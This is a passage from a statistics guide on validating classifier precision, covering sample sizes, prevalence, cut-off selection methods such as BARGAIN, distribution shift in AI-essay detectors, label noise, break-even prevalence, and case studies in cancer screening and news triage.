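The smallest test needs only 29 flags, but it rejects many good classifiers. A classifier with a true precision of 95% would get all 29 right only 23% of the time. With 180 flags, it would have about an 80% chance of passing. A classifier with a true precision of 92% would need about 1,300 flags for the same chance, because its precision is so close to the minimum.

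Collecting the flags takes longer when positives are rare. If every flag is correct, the number of cases to screen is the number of flags divided by prevalence × recall. With 80% recall, that gives:

| Prevalence | Cases screened for 29 flags | Cases screened for 299 flags |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 363 | 3,738 |
| 1% | 3,625 | 37,375 |
| 0.1% | 36,250 | 373,750 |

Reviewers need to label only the flagged cases, so the main constraint may be the time it takes to collect them. At 0.1% prevalence, a service that screens a million messages a day would have 299 flags within nine hours, while a clinic that sees 10,000 patients a year would need 37 years.

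### Test sets with extra positives

Developers often avoid the wait by adding positives to the test set. Suppose a test set has 1,000 positives and 1,000 negatives, and the classifier flags 900 of the positives and none of the negatives. Those 900 error-free flags are about three times the 299 needed to establish 99% precision, but they establish it only for a population in which half the cases are positive.

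To estimate precision in a population with a different prevalence, the developer needs the false-positive rate, which is estimated from the 1,000 negatives in the test set. A classifier with a false-positive rate of 0.3% would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of them. In a million cases at 0.1% prevalence, a classifier with that rate and 90% recall would make 900 correct flags and about 3,000 wrong ones. A classifier with no false positives in the test could therefore have a precision as low as 23% in that population.

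At this prevalence, 90% precision requires a false-positive rate of about 0.01% or less. To show that the rate is this low, the developer needs to test about 30,000 negatives without a false positive. Adding positives helps measure recall but doesn't reduce the number of negatives needed.

A precision estimate based on a few false positives is almost as uncertain as one based on none. The previous section's estimate of 51% precision for GPT-5.5 in screening agent skills relied on about three false positives among 447 harmless skills. The 95% interval for the model's false-positive rate runs from about 0.14% to 1.95%. With the same recall and prevalence, its precision could be between 27% and 84%.

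### Choosing among many cut-offs

These sample sizes apply to one classifier with one cut-off, chosen in advance. A developer who tries many cut-offs and keeps one that passes is partly selecting for luck. If 20 cut-offs all fell short of the minimum and each had an independent 5% chance of passing, at least one would pass 64% of the time. Real cut-offs share many of the same flags, so their results are correlated and the chance of a false pass is lower, but it can still be well above 5%.

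In *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, Brom and Weigang (2026) compared ways of setting cut-offs for models that choose among options a user describes, such as which department should handle a message. They required a minimum accuracy among the decisions the model makes alone, which is the counterpart of precision. Cut-offs chosen by measured accuracy exceeded the permitted failure rate in 147 of 190 evaluations. Learn then Test, which treats the choice of a cut-off as a series of statistical tests and controls their combined error, exceeded it in none, but failed in some further checks on new items.

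The simplest correction is to choose the cut-off on one set of labelled cases and test it on another, as *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (2026) recommends for a related problem. This makes each set smaller, but the test involves only one cut-off, so the ordinary calculation applies.

Another correction divides the permitted chance of failure among all the candidates. *ShiftGuard* (2026), a study of image classifiers, considered 315 combinations of method, cut-off and amount of calibration data. It divided a 5% chance of failure by 315, leaving about 0.016% for each combination. For a 90% minimum, this raises the number of error-free flags needed only from 29 to 84.

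A developer can test cut-offs in a fixed order, from the strictest down, and stop at the first failure. Each test can then use the full 5% error allowance instead of a share of it. The procedure can choose a cut-off with precision below the minimum only if it wrongly passes the first such cut-off it reaches. If the chance of that is at most 5%, the chance of choosing any such cut-off is also at most 5%, however many are on the list.

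### BARGAIN, step by step

*Cut Costs, Not Accuracy* (Zeighami, Shankar and Parameswaran, 2025) uses this ordering in a method called BARGAIN. The method searches a large collection of documents, for example to find court opinions that reverse an earlier ruling, without running an expensive language model on every one. A cheap model scores all the documents, and the expensive one, called the oracle, labels a sample. BARGAIN then looks for the lowest cut-off at which the cheap model's flags meet a minimum precision.

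The user chooses the minimum, the permitted chance of missing it and the number of labels to pay for. In the main experiments these were 90%, 10% and 400. The method then works as follows:

1. It sorts the documents by score and places 20 candidate cut-offs at equal steps through the ranking.
2. Starting with the strictest cut-off, it draws a random document from those above it and asks the oracle for a label.
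3. After each label, it tests whether the evidence for 90% precision is strong enough. If not, it draws another document.
4. Once a cut-off passes, it moves to the next one down. It can reuse earlier labels.
5. When the labels run out, it returns the last cut-off that passed.

Step 3 needs a special test because it checks the result after every label and stops at the first success. With an ordinary test, each check would be another chance to pass by luck, which statisticians call the peeking problem. BARGAIN's test works like a series of bets. A gambler starts with $1 and bets that each flag is correct, at odds that would be fair if precision were exactly 90%. If the true precision is 90% or less, the gambler can't expect to gain, and the chance of ever reaching $10 is at most one in ten. Reaching $10 at any point is therefore good evidence that precision is above 90%.

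For a 5% chance of failure, the target would be $20. A gambler who staked everything on each flag would multiply the money by 1/0.9 with each correct flag and pass $20 at the 29th, the same number as in the simple calculation. BARGAIN makes smaller bets so that one wrong flag does not end the test.

Drawing labels from above the cut-off matters most when positives are rare. On a collection of 11,165 texts, 2% of them positive, BARGAIN's cut-offs had an average recall of 88%. A simpler method with the same guarantee labelled 400 texts chosen at random from the whole collection, and its average recall was 3%. About eight of 400 random texts would be positive, so the simpler method had too few flags to justify a useful cut-off.

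Many earlier methods accepted a cut-off if its measured precision reached the target. Zeighami and colleagues cite tests in which such methods often had a true precision below 65% when the target was 90%. A later method, SUPG, offers a guarantee, but it relies on an approximation that is reliable only in large samples. On a dataset that Zeighami and colleagues altered to be difficult, SUPG missed its target more than 75% of the time, when the permitted limit was 10%.

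A claimed guarantee can also be wrong. In *ACTIS*, Marchant, Borovica-Gajic and colleagues (2026) audited systems that promise minimums for both precision and recall. With 95% targets and a permitted failure rate of 5%, LOTUS exceeded that rate on 38 of 42 benchmarks, ScaleDoc on 27, and an extension of BARGAIN on none. The causes included testing many cut-offs without a correction and using approximations that become inaccurate when positives are rare. Marchant and colleagues call an unsound guarantee "arguably worse than having no guarantee at all", because people rely on it.

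### Essay detectors on new essays

Even a sound guarantee covers only cases like those in the test. *DACTYL* shows how much this can matter for detectors of AI-written student essays. It set cut-offs for two detectors on its own test essays, using either a minimum precision or a maximum false-positive rate, and then applied the same cut-offs to essays from other sources. The last column is calculated from the error rates on the new essays.

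| Detector | Rule for the cut-off | Human essays flagged: original test | Human essays flagged: new essays | Precision on new essays | Precision if 10% of new essays were AI-written |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT | Precision at least 95% | 1.9% | 93.4% | 56% | 10% |
| | Precision at least 99% | 0.4% | 92.4% | 55% | 10% |
| | False-positive rate at most 5% | 4.9% | 94.7% | 56% | 10% |
| | False-positive rate at most 1% | 1.0% | 92.9% | 56% | 10% |
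| DeBERTa | Precision at least 95% | 1.9% | 6.6% | 95% | 61% |
| | Precision at least 99% | 0.4% | 0.7% | 99% | 93% |
| | False-positive rate at most 5% | 5.0% | 15.6% | 89% | 40% |
| | False-positive rate at most 1% | 1.0% | 3.0% | 97% | 77% |

The ModernBERT detector flagged more than nine in ten human essays under every rule. Its precision was no better than flagging essays at random, which would give 56% because that share of the new essays was AI-written. A larger test on the original essays wouldn't have prevented this. The cut-off for 99% precision was already based on more than 4,000 flagged essays, so the sampling error was only a few tenths of a percentage point.

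The DeBERTa detector held up much better, but its precision on the new essays overstates how well it did, because a larger share of them were AI-written. In the original test set, that share was about a quarter. At the original share, the cut-off chosen for 95% precision would have had a precision of about 82% on the new essays, because its false-positive rate had more than tripled. A cap on the false-positive rate does not depend on prevalence, but neither cap held on the new essays.

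Before using either kind of cut-off, a school should therefore test it on essays by its own students that it knows are human-written, such as work from before chatbots were available. If the detector flags none of 1,000 such essays, the school can be fairly confident that the detector's false-positive rate on essays of this kind is below 0.3%.

### Early cancer in Barrett's oesophagus

In Barrett's oesophagus, long-term acid reflux changes the lining of the gullet and raises the risk of cancer. Doctors regularly examine patients with a camera, but early cancers are rare and easy to miss. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (Jaspers, Caetano and colleagues, 2026) reports on RARE25, a competition in which 11 teams built software to find these cancers in images.

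The hidden test collection had 23,176 images without cancer or its precursors and 3,232 with them, a prevalence of 12%. To represent routine examinations, the organizers kept all the negative images and repeatedly sampled the positives at a ratio of 100 negatives to 1 positive. Keeping all the negatives made the estimates of false positives much steadier than a small realistic sample would have.

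The main measure was precision at the cut-off that catches 90% of the positives. The winning team's precision was 32% on the full collection and 3.5% at the realistic prevalence, where every other team was also below 4%. By Bayes' rule, the change in prevalence alone would reduce 32% to about 3.3%, so it accounts for essentially all of the drop.

The teams had measured much higher precision in their own tests. One team reported an average precision of 25% at 90% recall on the training images, about 5% of which were positive. Adjusting that for the lower prevalence in the test images gives about 6%, still above what any team achieved. Some of the remaining gap may be due to differences between hospitals, since the test images came from 12 medical centres and the training images from two.

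The internal results were also unreliable because there were few positives. The training set had only 158 positives, so a team that held out a fifth of the data had about 32 for testing. The cut-off for 90% recall then depends on the three or four positives with the lowest scores, and one unusual image can change it substantially. Another team, using a higher cut-off, measured an internal precision of 78% from 21 correct flags out of 27, which gives a 95% interval of about 58% to 91%. Jaspers and colleagues consider it essential to report precision at the required recall together with its uncertainty.

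### Near-duplicates

The calculations above assume that the flagged messages are independent of one another. If 299 flagged messages are near-copies of 29 originals, finding no errors among them is closer to evidence for 90% precision than for 99%. The KinyaMed test set is an extreme case of this problem, with thousands of messages generated from nine sentences.

One remedy is to resample whole groups when calculating the interval. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which compared reviews of scientific papers, resampled all the comparisons from the same paper together. Resampling the comparisons individually would probably have made the interval too narrow, because comparisons from the same paper tend to be alike. A developer of a spam filter could likewise resample all the messages from the same sender together.

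Duplicates shared between training and test data can make a classifier look better than it is, because it may have memorized the answers. One RARE25 team suspected that the public images it had trained on overlapped with the competition's, and warned that this might have inflated its internal results. Removing duplicates before splitting the data is the only real fix, since a wider interval doesn't correct a biased estimate.

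### Wrong labels

More data doesn't correct mistakes in the labels. Suppose a classifier's true precision is 80%, and reviewers confirm all its correct flags but also approve half of the wrong ones. Its measured precision will be about 90%, however many flags they check. Rejecting correct flags can make a high minimum unreachable. If reviewers reject 2% of them, even a perfect classifier will have a measured precision of about 98% and fail a 99% minimum.

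If a developer knows how often reviewers approve correct and wrong flags, a simple correction is available:

true precision = (measured precision − approval rate for wrong flags) / (approval rate for correct flags − approval rate for wrong flags)

In the first example, this gives (0.9 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or 80%. The approval rates must be estimated from cases with more reliable labels, and uncertainty in those estimates widens the interval. *Robust Conformalized Selection with Noisy Responses* (2026) develops more formal guarantees for selecting cases when some labels are wrong.

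Agreement between reviewers is useful but limited evidence. Wang, Hahn and colleagues (2025), in *A chart review process aided by natural language processing*, tested an algorithm that identifies self-harm from the diagnosis codes in insurance claims. Two reviewers checked the algorithm against patients' notes and agreed on all of the first 30 cases. By the same arithmetic as before, they could still disagree on nearly 10% of cases overall, and even where they agree, both could be making the same mistake.

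BARGAIN takes its labels from another language model, so it guarantees only agreement with that model. If that model mislabels 5% of the flagged documents, 90% agreement could mean a true precision anywhere from 85% to 95%.

### Checking only some of the cases

The flags that are easiest to check may not be typical. In the self-harm study, the algorithm flagged 535 patients, but 270 of them had no suitable notes to review. Among the other 265, precision was 63%. Wang and colleagues assumed that precision was the same for the patients they couldn't check. Without that assumption, precision for all 535 could be anywhere from 31%, if every unchecked flag was wrong, to 82%, if every one was right.

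Appeals can give a misleading estimate of a classifier's precision. Suppose a platform closes 1,000 accounts, 100 of their owners appeal and 40 of them win. Counting only successful appeals as errors gives a precision of 96%, which could be too high because many people with a good case may never appeal. Counting only the accounts whose owners appealed gives 60%, which is probably too low because people with a good case are more likely to appeal. Reviewing a random sample of closed accounts would give a much better estimate.

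Recall calculated from flagged cases alone would always be 100%, so reviewers also need to label some unflagged ones. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) labelled 200 skills for AI agents, both flagged and unflagged. Its classifier had caught 52 of the 63 vulnerable skills and wrongly flagged 8 of the 137 harmless ones, so 52 of its 60 flags were correct.

When positives are rare, each missed positive found in a small sample of unflagged cases represents many others, so the estimate of recall is very uncertain. After reviewing 120 patients, Wang and colleagues estimated recall at 93%, with an interval from 21% to 94%.

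### Requiring the lower bound to clear the minimum

A deployment criterion should therefore require the lower confidence bound for precision, rather than the estimate, to reach the minimum. If the upper bound is below the minimum, the classifier fails. If the minimum lies between the two bounds, the test does not show whether the classifier meets it.

Wang and colleagues used a rule of this kind, with a minimum of 75%. They reviewed patients in batches of ten, half of them flagged, and would have accepted the algorithm once the lower bound exceeded 75%. Instead, the upper bound fell below 75% after 12 batches, when precision was 60% with an interval from 47% to 72%. They reviewed all 530 patients anyway to see what they would have lost by stopping early, and precision barely changed, rising to 63%.

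They used Bayesian intervals, which they say need no correction for repeated checks. That is true if the intervals are meant to describe what to believe given the data and the starting assumptions, but such intervals do not limit how often bad classifiers pass. To limit that rate to 5%, a developer should fix the number of flags in advance or use a test designed for repeated checks, such as BARGAIN's.

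The rule puts the burden of proof on the developer, so some good classifiers will have to wait for approval, especially where positives are rare. In the meantime, the developer can run the classifier without acting on its flags, or have a person decide every flagged case. Either way, reviewers can label flagged cases until there are enough for the test.

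## How conclusions change with the minimum chosen

Suppose a classifier has 80% recall and a 2% false-positive rate, and its developer has tested it on so many cases that sampling error hardly matters. Whether it is fit to deploy still depends on the minimum precision chosen and on how common positives are.

| Prevalence | Precision | Minimum 50% | Minimum 80% | Minimum 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
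| 10% | 82% | pass | pass | fail |
| 5% | 68% | pass | fail | fail |
| 2% | 45% | fail | fail | fail |
| 1% | 29% | fail | fail | fail |

At 5% prevalence, a developer who requires 50% precision can call the tool safe to deploy, while one who requires 80% has to reject it on the same test results. Developers may pick round numbers like these because they sound strict enough. But by the cost rule, a developer who picks 80% and one who picks 90% disagree by more than a factor of two about how bad a wrong flag is relative to how good a correct one is, probably without knowing it.

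Some researchers apply a minimum without choosing it, because they judge classifiers by accuracy. This treats both kinds of error as equally bad, which amounts to requiring each flag to have at least a 50% chance of being correct. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, used a language model to survey 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences. At two of the conferences, more than half of the papers on classifiers like these reported accuracy.

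### The break-even prevalence

The break-even prevalence is the lowest prevalence at which a tool meets a given minimum. In Bayes' rule, setting the odds after a flag equal to the odds that the minimum represents, and writing m for the minimum, gives

prevalence / (1 − prevalence) = m / (1 − m) × false-positive rate / recall

and solving for prevalence gives

break-even prevalence = m × false-positive rate / (m × false-positive rate + (1 − m) × recall)

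The tool above has a likelihood ratio of 40. A minimum precision of 50% requires odds of at least 1 to 1 after a flag, so the odds before it must be at least 1 to 40, a prevalence of 2.4%. The table adds three tools from earlier sections.

| Tool | Likelihood ratio | Break-even for 50% | Break-even for 80% | Break-even for 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS high-risk flag for violence | 4.3 | 19% | 48% | 68% |
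| Gemini 2.5 Pro on fabricated citations | 9.5 | 9.5% | 30% | 49% |
| The tool above | 40 | 2.4% | 9.1% | 18.4% |
| Blood test, then ultrasound, for ovarian cancer | about 600 | 0.17% | 0.7% | 1.5% |

Developers should report the break-even prevalence whenever they say whether a classifier meets a minimum precision. Without it, a buyer cannot check whether a claim such as "meets an 80% minimum" holds for their own cases. If the developer adds that the claim holds wherever at least 9.1% of cases are positive, the operator of a platform where 3% of accounts are fraudulent can see that they need a better tool or a good reason to accept a lower minimum.

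The break-even prevalence is only as accurate as the error rates used to calculate it, and these may change in a new population. They are also uncertain because they are estimated from samples. If the 2% false-positive rate came from 10 errors among 500 negatives, the break-even prevalence for a 50% minimum could be anywhere from about 1.2% to 4.4%.

### Lowering the minimum for cancer referrals

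Changing the minimum also changes how many cases are flagged, sometimes by a surprising amount. Moore, Price and colleagues (2021), in *The impact of changing risk thresholds*, estimated what would happen if England lowered NICE's 3% minimum for urgent cancer investigation. They searched the 2016 records of 150,921 patients aged 40 or over for symptoms and test results linked to 11 common cancers. They counted a patient twice if that patient qualified for investigation for two cancers.

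| Minimum precision | Qualifying records | Increase over 3% | Of which oesophagus or stomach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 8,576 | | 211 |
| 2% | 9,291 | 8% | 249 |
| 1% | 19,517 | 128% | 5,044 |

Moore and colleagues give the last increase as 136%, from 8,261 to 19,517, but the 8,261 leaves out 315 records that would qualify at 3% only after a positive test from a GP. Their 8% figure includes such records, and including them here as well makes the increase 128%. They also say that eligibility for gastrointestinal investigation would grow more than 30-fold at 1%, but their counts for the oesophagus and stomach show a 24-fold increase.

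Few patients have symptoms with a cancer risk between 2% and 3%, so lowering the minimum from 3% to 2% adds little work. Many more have symptoms with a risk between 1% and 2%, especially of cancer of the oesophagus or stomach, which accounts for nearly half of the records added by lowering the minimum from 2% to 1%. GPs have no test of their own to sort these patients, so the extra work would fall on already strained endoscopy clinics.

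About a third of the second step comes from how the study counts. At 3% and 2%, patients with lower-risk symptoms of bowel, lung or ovarian cancer count only if a test arranged by their GP is positive. At 1%, they all count, which adds about 3,550 records. If GPs kept testing these patients first, the total would be about 16,000, an increase of 86%. The increase is also smaller when counting people instead of records. Excluding those who qualify through a GP's test, the number of people rises by 54%, from 6,898 at 3% to 10,649 at 1%.

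Moore and colleagues describe the extra investigations from moving to 2% as "modest and manageable". They didn't measure the benefit, and they warn that 8% more investigations may not produce 8% more early diagnoses. The counts at 2% and 1% are probably too low, because GPs often don't code vague symptoms. Moving to 1% would add many more investigations but could still be justified, since roughly one in 50 to one in 100 of the newly qualifying records would belong to someone with the cancer in question. Someone who would accept 99 fruitless investigations to find one cancer should favour the change, while someone who would accept only 32 should oppose it.

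### Choosing from a table of workloads

People who can't put a number on the harm of each kind of error may still be able to choose between consequences. In *Operationalizing AI for Good*, Abilov, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe a classifier they built for Insecurity Insight, which reports on violence affecting aid work. The classifier flags news articles for the organization's experts to review. Insecurity Insight originally asked for a recall of at least 85%, to avoid missing relevant articles. But the project was adding a very large database of news, and at that recall the number of English articles to review would have risen from 46 a week to 951.

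The researchers ran the new system alongside the old one for two weeks and drew up a table of options. The last column here is calculated from their figures.

| Cut-off | Recall | Precision | Articles to review per week | Relevant articles among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.184 | 85% | 78.5% | 951 | 747 |
| 0.646 | 79% | 80.2% | 803 | 644 |
| 0.943 | 53% | 85.4% | 484 | 413 |
| 0.951 | 41% | 90.3% | 367 | 331 |

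Insecurity Insight gave up its recall requirement and chose the last row, with a minimum precision of 90%. A minimum of 80% would have allowed the second row, with almost twice the recall. The organization needed a shorter list. Higher precision can't have been the main reason for its choice, since 71% of the 584 articles that the strictest cut-off removed were relevant. It accepted lower minimums in other languages, 80% for Arabic and about 62% for French, because there were fewer articles to review. If the minimum had been based on the harm of a wrong flag, there would have been little reason for it to differ by language.

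A limit on articles per week would have expressed this constraint more directly. It would also have capped the workload if the volume of news doubled, whereas a minimum precision would have let the workload double too.

Four months after launch, the experts were confirming 154 relevant articles a week, up from 43, and precision in English was 92%. The classifier was flagging 496 articles a week in the three languages, but the experts labelled only 171, so their time still limited how many relevant articles they found.

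### Scoring over a range

When people can't agree on one minimum or don't know the prevalence, they can score classifiers over a range of values. In *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025) fix how bad a false negative is relative to a false positive, then average a classifier's net benefit between a lower and an upper bound on prevalence. The bounds can come from experts, surveys or earlier estimates. Because prevalence can differ between populations by a factor of ten or more, the average spreads its weight evenly over the log odds of prevalence. For example, if the bounds are 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000, about half the weight falls above 1 in 1,000 and half below.

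At each prevalence, the method adjusts the classifier's scores by Bayes' rule and applies the cut-off that the costs imply, so the scores have to work as probabilities. The method also assumes that only the prevalence changes, not what positives or negatives look like.

Their companion paper on binary classification holds prevalence fixed and averages over a range of error costs. Each cost ratio implies a minimum chance that a single flag is correct, so the score is an average over a range of minimums, and lower is better. Flores and colleagues apply this score to tamoxifen, a drug that doctors may offer to women with a raised risk of breast cancer. Sources disagree on whether the risk that justifies treatment is 1.66%, 2% or 3%. The researchers compare three ordinary models with one they adjusted during training to do well at around 2%.

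| Range of risk thresholds | Each ordinary model | Model adjusted for 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% to 100% | 0.0263 | 0.0415 |
| 1.66% to 3% | 0.000662 | 0.000545 |

The first row gives the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which equals the average loss over every possible cost ratio. The adjusted model clearly has the worst Brier score, but within the disputed range its loss is 18% lower than the others'. Moderate changes to the range's bounds don't alter this ranking, so doctors could choose the adjusted model without first settling whether to treat at 1.66% or 3%.

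### What an average hides

An average can mislead someone who has to decide for one place. Take the tool with 80% recall and a 2% false-positive rate again, and suppose that a wrong flag does as much harm as a correct one does good. Per 10,000 cases, its net benefit at a fixed cut-off is:

| Prevalence | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80 | 198 | −118 |
| 2% | 160 | 196 | −36 |
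| 5% | 400 | 190 | +210 |
| 10% | 800 | 180 | +620 |

The average is +169, so a company selling the tool to four such customers could truthfully say that it does good on average, even though two of the four would be better off without it. The method of Flores and colleagues would limit the harm by adjusting the cut-off for each prevalence, but a customer at 1% prevalence still couldn't tell from the average how little the tool would help.

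Averaging over costs can also rank two models differently depending on whether the calculation holds constant the benefit of a correct flag or the harm of a wrong one, a problem that Benitez-Aurioles, Wynants and colleagues (2026) describe in *The continuous net benefit*. Suppose model X beats model Y by the equivalent of one correct flag per 1,000 cases when the minimum is 10%, and loses by two when the minimum is 50%. If a correct flag is worth the same at both minimums, Y is ahead overall by one correct flag. If a wrong flag does the same harm at both, the differences have to be counted in wrong flags. A correct flag is worth nine wrong ones at a 10% minimum and one at 50%, so X gains nine and loses two, and is ahead overall by seven wrong flags.

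Calculating an average over a range of minimums also requires someone to judge how much is at stake at each one. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues give the example of a drug that matters little to one group of patients, with a threshold of 10%, and is a matter of life and death for another, with a threshold of 11%. Weighting the two groups equally would make no sense. They recommend using an average only alongside the full net benefit curve. In their examples, on heart disease, the average led to much the same conclusions as a single threshold, partly because the models ranked consistently across the range. If the models' curves cross, which model is better depends on the minimum, so the person choosing between them needs to see where the crossing occurs.

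### A sensitivity analysis, step by step

A sensitivity analysis keeps the separate results visible. For a minimum precision, it could go like this:

1. Before testing, write down the minimum and the reason for it, preferably a judgement about harm and benefit.
2. Also before testing, write down the range of minimums that the people affected could reasonably defend, and the plausible range of prevalence.
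3. Test the classifier and record its recall and false-positive rate, with their uncertainty.
4. Calculate precision across the range of prevalence, and the break-even prevalence for each minimum.
5. Find where the verdict changes and, if there are several tools, where their ranking by net benefit changes.
6. Give the verdict at the minimum fixed in step 1, and say whether it holds across both ranges.

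Step 6 needs only two checks, because precision rises with prevalence. A tool passes across the full range of minimums and prevalences if it meets the highest minimum at the lowest prevalence, and it fails across that range if it misses the lowest minimum at the highest prevalence. Otherwise, the verdict depends on the choice of minimum, prevalence, or both.

Suppose a developer considers a wrong flag twice as bad as a correct one is good, which gives a minimum of 67%. Others could defend anything from 50% to 80%. The best estimate of prevalence is 2%, with a plausible range of 1% to 5%. Three tools all have 80% recall:

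| False-positive rate | Precision at 1% prevalence | Precision at 2% | Precision at 5% | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 89% | 94% | 98% | Pass, robust |
| 2% | 29% | 45% | 68% | Fail, fragile |
| 10% | 7% | 14% | 30% | Fail, robust |

The exact minimum is not worth debating for the first and last tools. For the middle one, the next step is to measure prevalence. Its break-even prevalence is 2.4% for a minimum of 50%, 4.8% for 67% and 9.1% for 80%. If an audit finds that prevalence is below 2.4%, the tool fails at every minimum in the range, so there is no need to settle on one. If prevalence is 4%, the tool meets a 50% minimum but not a 67% one, and the people affected have to discuss how harmful a wrong flag is.

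The minimum at which two classifiers swap rank can differ from the minimum at which one of them starts to fail. Of the two classifiers in the section on F1, A fails and B passes at minimums between 49% and 84%. But A has the higher net benefit only at minimums below 32%, which is the precision of the extra flags it makes. Between 32% and 49%, both pass and B is the better choice.

*A reproducible open-data framework for interpretable breast cancer diagnosis and cytopathology education* applied a similar approach to a model that sends suspicious samples for expert review. It fixed a range of thresholds in advance, from 5%, where missing a malignancy is 19 times as bad as an unnecessary review, to 30%, where it is 2.3 times as bad. It also plotted results for thresholds up to 95% to show how they depend on the threshold chosen, but did not recommend using the model above 30%.

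### The argument over fixed lines

One objection to fixing a minimum in advance is that any exact line is arbitrary. With an 80% minimum, a tool with 79% precision fails and one with 81% passes, although users would not notice the difference. Statisticians have had a similar argument about p-values, which measure how surprising a result would be if there were no real effect. Researchers conventionally call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05, and some want to abolish this cutoff.

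Ioannidis (2019) defends rules set in advance, arguing that most studies otherwise leave enough leeway to manipulate the data. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) similarly suggests that having AI companies define an acceptable level of risk before they estimate the actual risk may prevent motivated reasoning about what is acceptable.

Critics of fixed minimums argue that decisions should depend on costs, benefits and probabilities instead. This is a good reason not to adopt 90% out of habit, but a minimum derived from the cost rule already takes costs and benefits into account. Mayo (2019) draws the same distinction for p-values, supporting a minimum standard specified in advance for each test but opposing one value used habitually for all of them. Mayo also wants researchers to report the value they obtained, whether or not it meets the standard. For a classifier, that means reporting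 "78%, below the minimum of 80%" rather than just "fail", so that readers with a different minimum can judge the result for themselves.

There is good evidence that choosing a number after seeing the data leads to overstated results, at least when the number is a cut-off. Levis, Bhandari and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool*, drew thousands of simulated studies from the real answers of 44,503 people. In studies of 100 people, the cut-off that looked best ranged from 2 to 21 points, and using it overstated recall by an average of 6.4 percentage points, compared with 1.8 in studies of 1,000. With a cut-off fixed in advance, the average error was less than one percentage point at every study size.

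Lowering the minimum precision to match the result leaves the measured precision unchanged but makes the verdict worthless, because no classifier can then fail. Choosing the ranges for a sensitivity analysis after the test creates a similar problem. For instance, a developer could make a fragile pass look robust by leaving out 1% prevalence, so step 2 fixes the ranges before the test.

Insecurity Insight was right to change its criterion after seeing results, because it had learned that its original requirement would produce 20 times as many articles as its staff were used to reviewing. It made the decision itself and would bear the consequences, and later articles provided a fresh check on precision. A developer who lowers a minimum only because the tool missed it has learned nothing new about the burden of using the tool.

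Reporting rules can make such changes visible. *The STARD reporting guideline for writing diagnostic accuracy study articles*, from the EQUATOR Network, asks researchers to explain their cut-offs and to distinguish those they specified in advance from exploratory ones. STARD-AI, the version for AI-based tests (Sounderajah, Guni, Liu and colleagues, 2025), includes the same item in its checklist. Developers could treat minimum precision the same way. If they later think a minimum was wrong, they can publish the original verdict, explain what they have learned about harms or benefits, and apply the new minimum to a fresh set of cases.
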